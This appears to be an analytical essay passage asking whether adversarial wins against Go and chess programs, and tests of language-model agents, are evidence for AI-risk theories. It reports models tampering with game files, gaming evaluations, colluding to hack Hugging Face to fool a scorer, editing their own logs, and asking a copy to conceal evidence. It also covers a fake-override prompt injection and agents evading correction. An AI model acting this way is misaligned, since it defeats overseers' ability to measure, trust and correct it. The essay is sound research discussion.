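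People can recognise that these positions are drawn by reasoning about what the extra material could accomplish. Anyone who does so can predict that Stockfish's evaluation will be too high, so by Yudkowsky's definition Stockfish isn't epistemically efficient relative to that person. Its choice of moves is also inefficient only if the mistake worsens its result. It loses half a point if it gives up a win for a drawn position that it overrates, but nothing if every alternative was also a draw.

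These examples make it plausible that general reasoning would remove some blind spots, but there are reasons to doubt it would remove nearly all of them. People are general reasoners, yet most make the inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox, and others can predict this. A general ability also helps only if the system uses it at the right time. KataGo often estimates its winning chances at above 99% until just before it loses the ring. A general system that was equally confident would have no apparent reason to stop and count. It could check every group on every move, but it would also have to check for every other kind of error it might be making, all in limited time.

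General abilities can also bring new weaknesses. AlphaEvolve found a message that made the language models in its logic puzzle obey a fake system override. This worked only because the models understood language. KataGo can't read, so no message can trick it.

Training against itself would probably help a general system more than anything else. It would then have to keep repairing weaknesses as new attacks appeared, like the Go program built by Tseng and colleagues, which still lost to new attacks after nine rounds of repairs. A system with much more computing power might eventually find and fix every weakness, at least in Go. Less restricted domains have more possible attacks, and often no rules to settle who won.

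A direct experiment would pair KataGo with a general reasoning model that could inspect the board, run its own programs and veto moves. Researchers could train one adversary against the pair and another against KataGo alone, using equal compute. If general reasoning removes blind spots, the adversary that faces the pair should do much worse. But that adversary might instead find positions in which the reasoning model vetoes good moves.

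Arbital defines a superintelligence as better than every human at every cognitive problem, and predicts that it will be efficient in every domain. By that definition, no flaw in KataGo could show that a superintelligence would have flaws. But the first dangerous systems may not be superintelligent in this sense. A commenter under Arbital's page accused its author of switching between assuming extremely powerful agents and assuming that most of the difficulty comes from systems that are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The commenter wanted control methods that work across this whole range of systems. KataGo is a fairly good model of a system with uneven abilities, even if it is a poor model of a superintelligence.

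### How much should the Go results change anyone's mind?

Someone who takes the argument from generality seriously might consider three hypotheses: strong optimization removes foreseeable errors even in a narrow system, it removes them only in a general system, or it doesn't reliably remove them in either. The numbers below are illustrative. The middle column gives the chance that researchers would find a plan that repeatedly beats a superhuman Go program if the hypothesis were true.

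| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of finding such a plan | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| strong optimization is enough | 40% | 5% | 6% |
| it is enough only in a general system | 30% | 50% | 47% |
| it isn't enough even then | 30% | 50% | 47% |

Each value in the last column is the product of the two numbers in its row, divided by the sum of the three products. For the top row, the product is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 and the sum is 0.02 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.32, so the value is 0.02 / 0.32, or about 6%.

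Before the discovery, this person thought there was a 70% chance, the total for the top two rows, that a general system under strong optimization would be free of foreseeable errors. Afterwards the total is 53%. The narrowness objection is right that the ring attack can't distinguish between the two lower rows. But the attack still lowers the total, because some of this person's confidence rested on the idea that optimization is enough by itself.

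Someone who gave the top hypothesis no chance beforehand wouldn't change their mind. But that person can't cite the skill of chess engines as a precedent for efficiency, since on their view narrow programs were never likely to be efficient.

Seeing a chess engine accept shutdown has a likelihood ratio of 1 for the claim that advanced AI will resist shutdown, because the engine has no way to represent its off-switch and would accept shutdown whether or not the claim is true. Someone who gives the claim a 60% chance should stay at 60%, however many such engines they see.

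A test of a system that understands its situation and could interfere with its shutdown would be much more informative. Suppose such a system would accept shutdown in 30% of tests if the claim is true and in 95% if it is false. If the system accepts, the likelihood ratio is 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32, and the probability that the claim is true falls from 60% to 32%. If it resists, the ratio is 0.70/0.05 = 14, and the probability rises from 60% to 95%.

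### AlphaGo Zero and the speed of progress

Theorists of AI risk have also used Go programs as evidence for their claims. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a long argument about whether one AI system could quickly become more capable than the rest of the world combined, an event known in the debate as "foom". Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thought this unlikely. As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge of each domain and on specialised components from many companies.

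AlphaGo Zero, the forerunner of AlphaZero, appeared in October 2017. It learned without human games and became superhuman after three days of self-play. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) called it "an element of evidence" for his side. The program had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and become stronger as a result. One laboratory had built it with a simple design, without buying parts from an industry of suppliers. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than the best players, and no program had redesigned itself.

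Yudkowsky acknowledged that AlphaGo wasn't a general AI. But he thought that if progress had to be slow and specialised even for systems with humanlike generality, then a system without that generality shouldn't have advanced so fast on so little. He admitted that the speed had surprised him and he would have lost money betting against it.

Hanson replied that the debate was about a single system outgrowing the rest of the world across a range of tasks about as broad as the economy. Computer scientists already had many simple, general tools that outperform people, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and AlphaGo Zero added one more. Most practical problems still need complicated combinations of tools, and Hanson saw no sign that a few simple ones would soon be enough for everything. He thought the complexity of broad systems, such as the human brain, was better evidence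 about what general AI will require. In *How Different AGI Software*, which answered an earlier argument Yudkowsky had made from progress in Go, he accepted that a single innovation can sometimes make a big difference but argued that most value comes from many small ones.

One reader told Hanson that he was treating the result as essentially no evidence. Earlier Go programs had relied on complicated combinations of tools, and AlphaGo Zero replaced much of that with one network and a search. If this had, for illustration, a 60% chance on Yudkowsky's view and a 40% chance on Hanson's, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and someone undecided between the two should move from 50% to 60% on Yudkowsky's view. The result would be no evidence only if Hanson's view made a simple solution to Go just as likely as Yudkowsky's did. Hanson could fairly say this about one game, but then a Go program that needed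 a thousand specialised parts wouldn't have been evidence for his view either.

Yudkowsky wrote in his post that the absence of general intelligence doesn't mean we can't "get info about the importance and generality of algorithms". The same reasoning counts against the narrowness objection, because it implies that we can get information about what optimization does to foreseeable errors without waiting for a general system. A person who accepts AlphaGo Zero as evidence about the speed of progress can't reject KataGo's losses just because KataGo only plays Go.

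Yudkowsky has been fairly consistent about this. In 2016, he counted AlphaGo's loss in the fourth game against his own post, though he could have pointed out that AlphaGo was narrow. He later took the success of large language models, which also have fairly simple designs, as further evidence against Hanson. These models are general enough that the dispute no longer depends on Go.

### When a chess program is only an illustration

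Chess programs also appear in warnings aimed at the public. Russell (2019) wrote in the *New York Times* that expecting to switch off a superintelligence makes no more sense than expecting to find better moves than a superhuman chess or Go program. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people would lose to a generally more capable AI just as they lose to Stockfish. They add that nobody can predict exactly how, because predicting it would require being as good as the AI at achieving goals.

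A defender can say that these are illustrations, which can explain what a claim means without giving any reason to believe it. The chess comparison explains well how someone can be confident about a result but uncertain about the moves. If Russell or the book used it only for that, it would be unfair to cite the ring attack against them.

But readers will probably take the comparison with Stockfish as evidence as well as an explanation. It is persuasive partly because Stockfish beats everyone in even games. If amateurs regularly beat Stockfish with a trick they had learned from a computer, writers would probably stop using the comparison. Amateurs have beaten KataGo in that way. If the comparison had used the KataGo of 2023, it would have suggested that people usually lose to a superior player but may win if they have studied a copy of it beforehand.

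Arbital uses a similar example to show how great skill might overcome a large material disadvantage. It supposes that a superhuman Go program might beat the best human even after giving away two stones, then suggests that a sufficiently powerful AI might defeat the world's armies if it had a 72-hour head start and a machine for making proteins. Nine years after AlphaGo Zero, KataGo gave Shin Jin-seo two stones, won one game and lost two. One short match doesn't refute a statement about what "might" happen. But if winning at two stones would make the claim about armies more believable, losing the match should make it a little less so.

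Sceptics can be just as selective about when games count as evidence. It is inconsistent to cite the amateur's queen-odds wins to show that resources beat intelligence and then dismiss AlphaGo Zero because Go is only a game.

### The charge that the theory can't fail

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) raise a broader complaint against Yudkowsky and Soares. They accept that it would be unreasonable to demand an existing hostile superintelligence as evidence, but they argue that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if all its predictions are about future superintelligent systems and none can be tested on earlier ones. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu all work at Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the answer.

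Barnett and colleagues mainly dispute the book's prediction that AIs trained by current methods will end up with alien preferences. The evidence in the book's online appendix includes models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or flattered their users. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and flattery are all recognisably human. They compare suspecting that friendly AIs are hiding other motives to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone. Many motives could explain the cookies, they argue, but the sinister ones are implausible without specific evidence. They also say that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee how easily developers would get language models to behave in a friendly way, and claimed afterwards that their theory had always allowed for it.

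One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay replied that Yudkowsky had long ago anticipated people who would accept only empirical evidence. That reply doesn't quite answer Barnett and colleagues, who also attack the theory on its own terms. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which gave people tastes nobody would have predicted, such as a liking for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues point out that evolution can only change the genome, while training directly adjusts every parameter of a network. They think this makes the results of training much easier to predict.

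Others have replied that a prediction can be tested only against a rival view. Suppose two people watch a house fire. Both expect it to spread, but one thinks the dog inside will die and the other thinks it will escape. Nothing they see before the dog dies or escapes can decide between them, so neither prediction can be tested against the other until then. On this account, people who warned about AI made predictions that could be tested against the view that general AI was impossible, but none that could be tested against the view that the same technology would lead to a better outcome.

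This is a fair point about two theories that agree on everything anyone can observe so far. But a theory can also be untestable on its own. For example, someone who says the sky might or might not be green can't turn out to be wrong, unlike someone who predicts one or the other. A claim that is hard to test may still be true, but it becomes suspicious when people hold it with great confidence.

The charge of unfalsifiability is too broad when applied to the whole theory. The claims that require only strong optimization lead to predictions about existing programs. Some of those predictions could have failed, and the prediction of efficiency did fail for KataGo. If defenders now say that the efficiency claim was only ever about superintelligence, they make it unfalsifiable for the time being, and Barnett and colleagues would be right about that claim. The claims about shutdown and deception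 are different because strategic awareness was a condition of the argument from the start, and Arbital stated that condition long before anyone could use it as an excuse.

Barnett and colleagues are inconsistent when they call the theory untestable but also count the friendly behaviour of today's chatbots against it. If the theory makes no prediction about chatbots, their behaviour can't count against it. Barnett and colleagues could answer that the theory seems to make a prediction at first, but its defenders later revise it. Their complaint would then be about the defenders' conduct, and settling it would require comparing the defenders' earlier and later writing.

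They also dismiss the strange behaviour of language models on adversarial inputs, such as prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. They see no reason to expect that people will choose a superintelligence's inputs adversarially. A defender of efficiency could make the same excuse for KataGo, which plays very well until someone searches for positions that it misjudges. The excuse is weak in both cases, because people attack useful systems whenever they can gain by it.

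Yudkowsky and Soares also have a reply that doesn't depend on narrowness. They argue that engineers can test their ideas only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and that the ideas must then work the first time on one that could. Barnett and colleagues answer that there are many stages between harmless and all-powerful. Microsoft, for instance, is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect people to find and fix problems while AI passes through similar stages. The repairs to KataGo partly support this view, since people found a flaw in a program that was already much stronger than they were and reduced it over several attempts. But they could attack it thousands of times and start again after every failure because KataGo only played a board game and a lost game did no damage.

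## What happened when systems could act outside the game

According to the narrowness objection, game programs leave the outside world alone only because they can't represent or affect it. If so, a system with wider knowledge and more kinds of action should sometimes do things that no game program does. Language models that can use a computer made it possible to test this.

### Chess with access to the files

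The closest comparison uses chess itself. In 2025 Palisade Research set language models against Stockfish in games they could expect to lose, on a system where they could also reach the game's files. According to a summary in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 edited those files in a substantial fraction of trials, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried similar workarounds only after a hint that normal play would fail. (Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering.)

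Unlike Stockfish, these models had access to the game's files, and some tampered with them, as the objection predicts. They were also far weaker than Stockfish at chess, so the tampering required general knowledge of computers, not superhuman play.

But wide knowledge wasn't enough by itself, because GPT-4o also knew a great deal about files and still needed the hint to cheat. Training that rewards correct answers may have made the reasoning models readier to cheat, or they may just have been better at working out that they would lose and that the files offered another way to win. The second explanation is favoured by the effect of the hint, which supplied part of that reasoning and led the older models to behave similarly.

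### When cheating changes the measurement

All these models are now old. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

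METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In some tasks, for example, the model obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts.

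| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks. It solves three properly, passes five by cheating, and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% (three out of five) if the testers discard the cheating attempts. The model's time horizon is then below 16 hours by the first method and above 16 hours by the other two.

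METR doesn't consider any of its three estimates robust. Based on other benchmarks, it believed the model's skills were not far beyond its rivals', which makes the highest estimate hard to take literally.

A chess engine can win only by making legal moves, so its rating can be calculated without first deciding which wins count. When a system can act outside the task, someone has to decide which successes count before its strength can be measured. METR thinks the rate of cheating depends on the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions as well as on the model.

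METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly, since this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse tendencies. METR might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

This complicates any test of whether an AI will resist shutdown. In the earlier example, a resisting system would behave well in 30% of tests, and one peaceful result lowered the estimated probability that the system would resist from 60% to 32%. If a resisting system could recognise tests and behave well in 90% of them, the same result would lower that probability only to about 59%.

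OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it didn't change any conclusions because of their review, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, using several models including GPT-5.6 Sol. It intended to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. One of the three investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, had earlier debated the Go results with Adam Gleave.

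Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given them looked for another way to pass. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the required answers without doing the hacking. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained an answer, so they tried to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. They broke into Hugging Face to look for records of other runs that might help. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding the scorer, not stealing answers.

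As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check, and the agents could have passed with the answers they already had. Anyone who knew the real setup could have predicted that much of the agents' effort would be wasted. Someone who had read only the published description of the test might well have made the same mistake, so the agents were inefficient relative to OpenAI's staff but not necessarily relative to other people.

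The incident fits the claim about proxies, since the agents pursued a passing score after giving up on the task. It is also the best evidence so far for instrumental subgoals outside a game. The agents sought access to other companies' computers, information about the scorer and help from other agents, none of which was part of the task but all of which were useful for passing. This required them to combine knowledge of software, of the evaluation and of one another, a form of consequentialism across domains that chess programs lack.

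The evidence on self-preservation is less clear. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to wreck their own runs but would give the others useful information. This makes more sense if the agents shared a goal than if each cared only about its own score, because an agent can serve a shared goal by sacrificing itself. Some volunteers also had little to lose, since they believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway.

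At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% did so, apparently as small tests. In the cases METR examined, the agents' stated reasoning was about tricking the automated scorer, not people. This comes close to what theorists meant when they claimed that advanced AI will deliberately deceive its overseers, but they did not have in mind a program that grades answers.

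The 700 attackers aren't independent pieces of evidence, because they read each other's messages and some agents assigned work to others or pressed them to take part. METR also had to rely on AI systems to read most of the material. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR says any redaction of something important to its conclusions is noted.

### Are broader systems coherent?

If hundreds of agents can work toward one unwanted aim for days, general systems might seem to be becoming the coherent optimizers that the theory describes. Two studies tested this more directly, and their results seem to conflict.

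In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, to estimate how often a model prefers one outcome to the other.

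They then fitted a utility to each outcome, treating it as a random quantity with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, they compared the gap between the two means with the combined spread:

$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}, \qquad \text{chance of choosing } x = \Phi(z)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If $x$ has a mean of 1.0, $y$ has a mean of 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 73% of the time. If one set of utilities predicts nearly all the choices, the preferences are coherent.

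Utility functions fitted the preferences of larger models better. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for preference cycles like the one that cost the taxi passenger $150. Random preferences among three outcomes form a cycle 25% of the time, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%. Some models had higher fitted utilities for their own existence than for human well-being.

These are only stated preferences, and nothing happened to a model as a result of its answers. Averaging over the two orders can also hide inconsistency. A model that always picks the first option reverses its choice whenever the order changes, but the method records it as indifferent. And a model could learn a consistent ranking from human writing, in which most people would rather win a holiday than break a leg, without pursuing any of those outcomes.

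Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured what models do when they fail. They split a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same when the model repeats a task, and variance is the part that changes. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared bias of 4 and no variance. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has no bias and a variance of 4. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

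Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. The difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain this. When the researchers split the answers to each science question by length, variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer answers, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

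Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions but tended to have higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained networks of different sizes to imitate each step an optimizer took toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks got closer to that point, but bias fell faster than variance as size increased.

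Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measure, error-incoherence, is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because it is the share of total error that comes from variance. If a larger model cuts squared bias from 9 to 1 and variance from 9 to 4, its total error falls from 18 to 5, but its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%. The larger model is still more consistent in absolute terms and closer to what its designers wanted.

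Error-incoherence also differs from incoherence in Yudkowsky's sense. If Leela gave the same mismatched evaluations of a board and its mirror image every time, it would be incoherent without any variance. An agent whose errors are all variance and no bias meets his definition of epistemic efficiency, since nobody can predict which way it will be wrong. But it can still fail the test for efficient choices if it can try a problem repeatedly, because an observer can suggest averaging several answers instead of trusting one. Hägele and colleagues found that this reduces variance. Averaging often isn't possible for actions in the world, which can be hard to undo.

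The two studies are compatible because a model could rank outcomes consistently and still act inconsistently during a long task. Mazeika and colleagues asked models for single-letter answers, while Hägele and colleagues found the most variance in long chains of reasoning and action. A study could connect the two results by giving models long tasks that lead to outcomes they have already ranked, then checking whether they bring about the outcomes they ranked higher.

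The Hugging Face incident doesn't refute Hägele and colleagues either. They chose tasks whose scores they believed matched what people wanted, and they expect bias to dominate where the score is badly specified. The hacking test had tasks that an agent could pass only by cheating. Over 90% of the agents already active on the message board joined the attack, which looks much more like bias than variance. The comparison is inexact, though, because the agents influenced each other.

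### Human text as a rival explanation

Language models have a wider range of knowledge and actions than AlphaZero, and they also learned from an enormous amount of human writing, whereas AlphaZero never imitated anyone. Steven Byrnes (2025) explains in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that when the next letter in the training text is "a", a language model learns to produce "a" in that context, so the human behaviour it observes directly becomes its own way of behaving.

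Human writing is full of people who cheat at games, break into computers and hide the evidence. The models in Palisade's chess experiment may have tampered with the game because tampering worked, because people in stories do such things, or both. At Hugging Face, the agents' search for the scorer looks like optimization, but METR also noticed that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers", a tendency they could have learned from human text.

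Critics who cite friendly chatbots against the theory of superhuman optimizers face the same problem as defenders who cite models that cheat. Byrnes thinks a language model's apparent kindness is some evidence that it really is kind, because the model gets most of its habits from people. On his account, that kindness would tell us little about a system that never learned from people.

Researchers could separate the explanations by giving the same tasks to one language model at several stages of its reinforcement learning, which comes after it has learned from text. If tampering increased with this training even where the model's skill at the tasks stayed the same, imitation would be a poor explanation for the increase. Byrnes wrote in April 2025 that training by reward contributed a small but growing share of language models' abilities, and that sociopathic behaviour was growing with it.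 METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour.

### General agents trained mainly by reward

A cleaner test would use a system that learns as AlphaZero does but can act as widely as a language model.

| System | Learns mainly from | Can act outside its task |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, KataGo | reward | no |
| language-model agents | human text, then reward | yes |
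| the agents Silver and Sutton propose | reward | yes |

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that such agents are the next step for AI. David Silver was the first author of the AlphaZero papers, and Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning. They think game programs never carried over to real-life problems because a game is closed and has one precise reward, while real problems are open-ended and have many vague rewards. They also argue that language models gained breadth from human data but lost AlphaZero's ability to discover things for itself.

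"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes agents that learn for months or years from the results of their own actions. The rewards would come from measurable facts about the world, and users would help choose them. For someone who wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on their heart rate, sleep and daily steps. If the user became unhappy with the results, their feedback would change the reward.

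If an agent like this tampered with its score or resisted shutdown, imitation of people would be a much weaker explanation for its behavior. If it was able to do these things and didn't, that would be stronger evidence against the theory than a chatbot behaving well.

Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably take this form, but thinks it would be callous and deceptive by default. The fitness agent could earn its reward by attaching the step counter to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise. Silver and Sutton expect people to correct such mistakes gradually, for example by changing a paperclip maximizer's reward at the first signs of human concern. They admit that long-running autonomous agents leave people fewer chances to intervene and that nothing guarantees perfect alignment.

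Byrnes accepts that gradual correction works today. When the CoastRunners boat goes in circles, its programmers can switch it off and change the reward. But he expects this to fail once an agent can plan well enough to treat its programmers as an obstacle. Just as a person who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch, an agent that expects someone to edit its goals could hide its plans or copy itself elsewhere. The dispute is therefore about whether people can correct the reward before the agent can prevent it.

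He also points out that these agents use a learned value function to judge a plan before carrying it out, and receive the actual reward only afterwards. The value function can be badly wrong about unfamiliar plans, as KataGo's was about rings of stones. KataGo's developers could retrain it after it lost, but if the plan is to escape or to rewrite the reward, correction comes too late. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes predicts that flawed rewards will again become a serious problem in such systems, because programmers write reward functions in code and not in ordinary language.

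Silver and Sutton called the transition "imminent" in April 2025. Their main example was AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. Although little of this data came from humans, AlphaProof works only in formal mathematics, so it can't be used to test claims about shutdown. As far as published work shows, a general agent trained almost entirely by reward is still a proposal.

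Researchers could run a small version of the test now. They could train one agent from scratch in a simulated world where it can reach its off-switch and the machine that computes its score, and where an operator sometimes uses the switch. A second agent would get the same training but could only see the switch and the machine, not reach them. A third would learn from human text before getting the same training as the first. Comparing the first agent with the second would show how access to the switch and the machine changes behavior, and comparing it with the third would show the effect of learning from human text.
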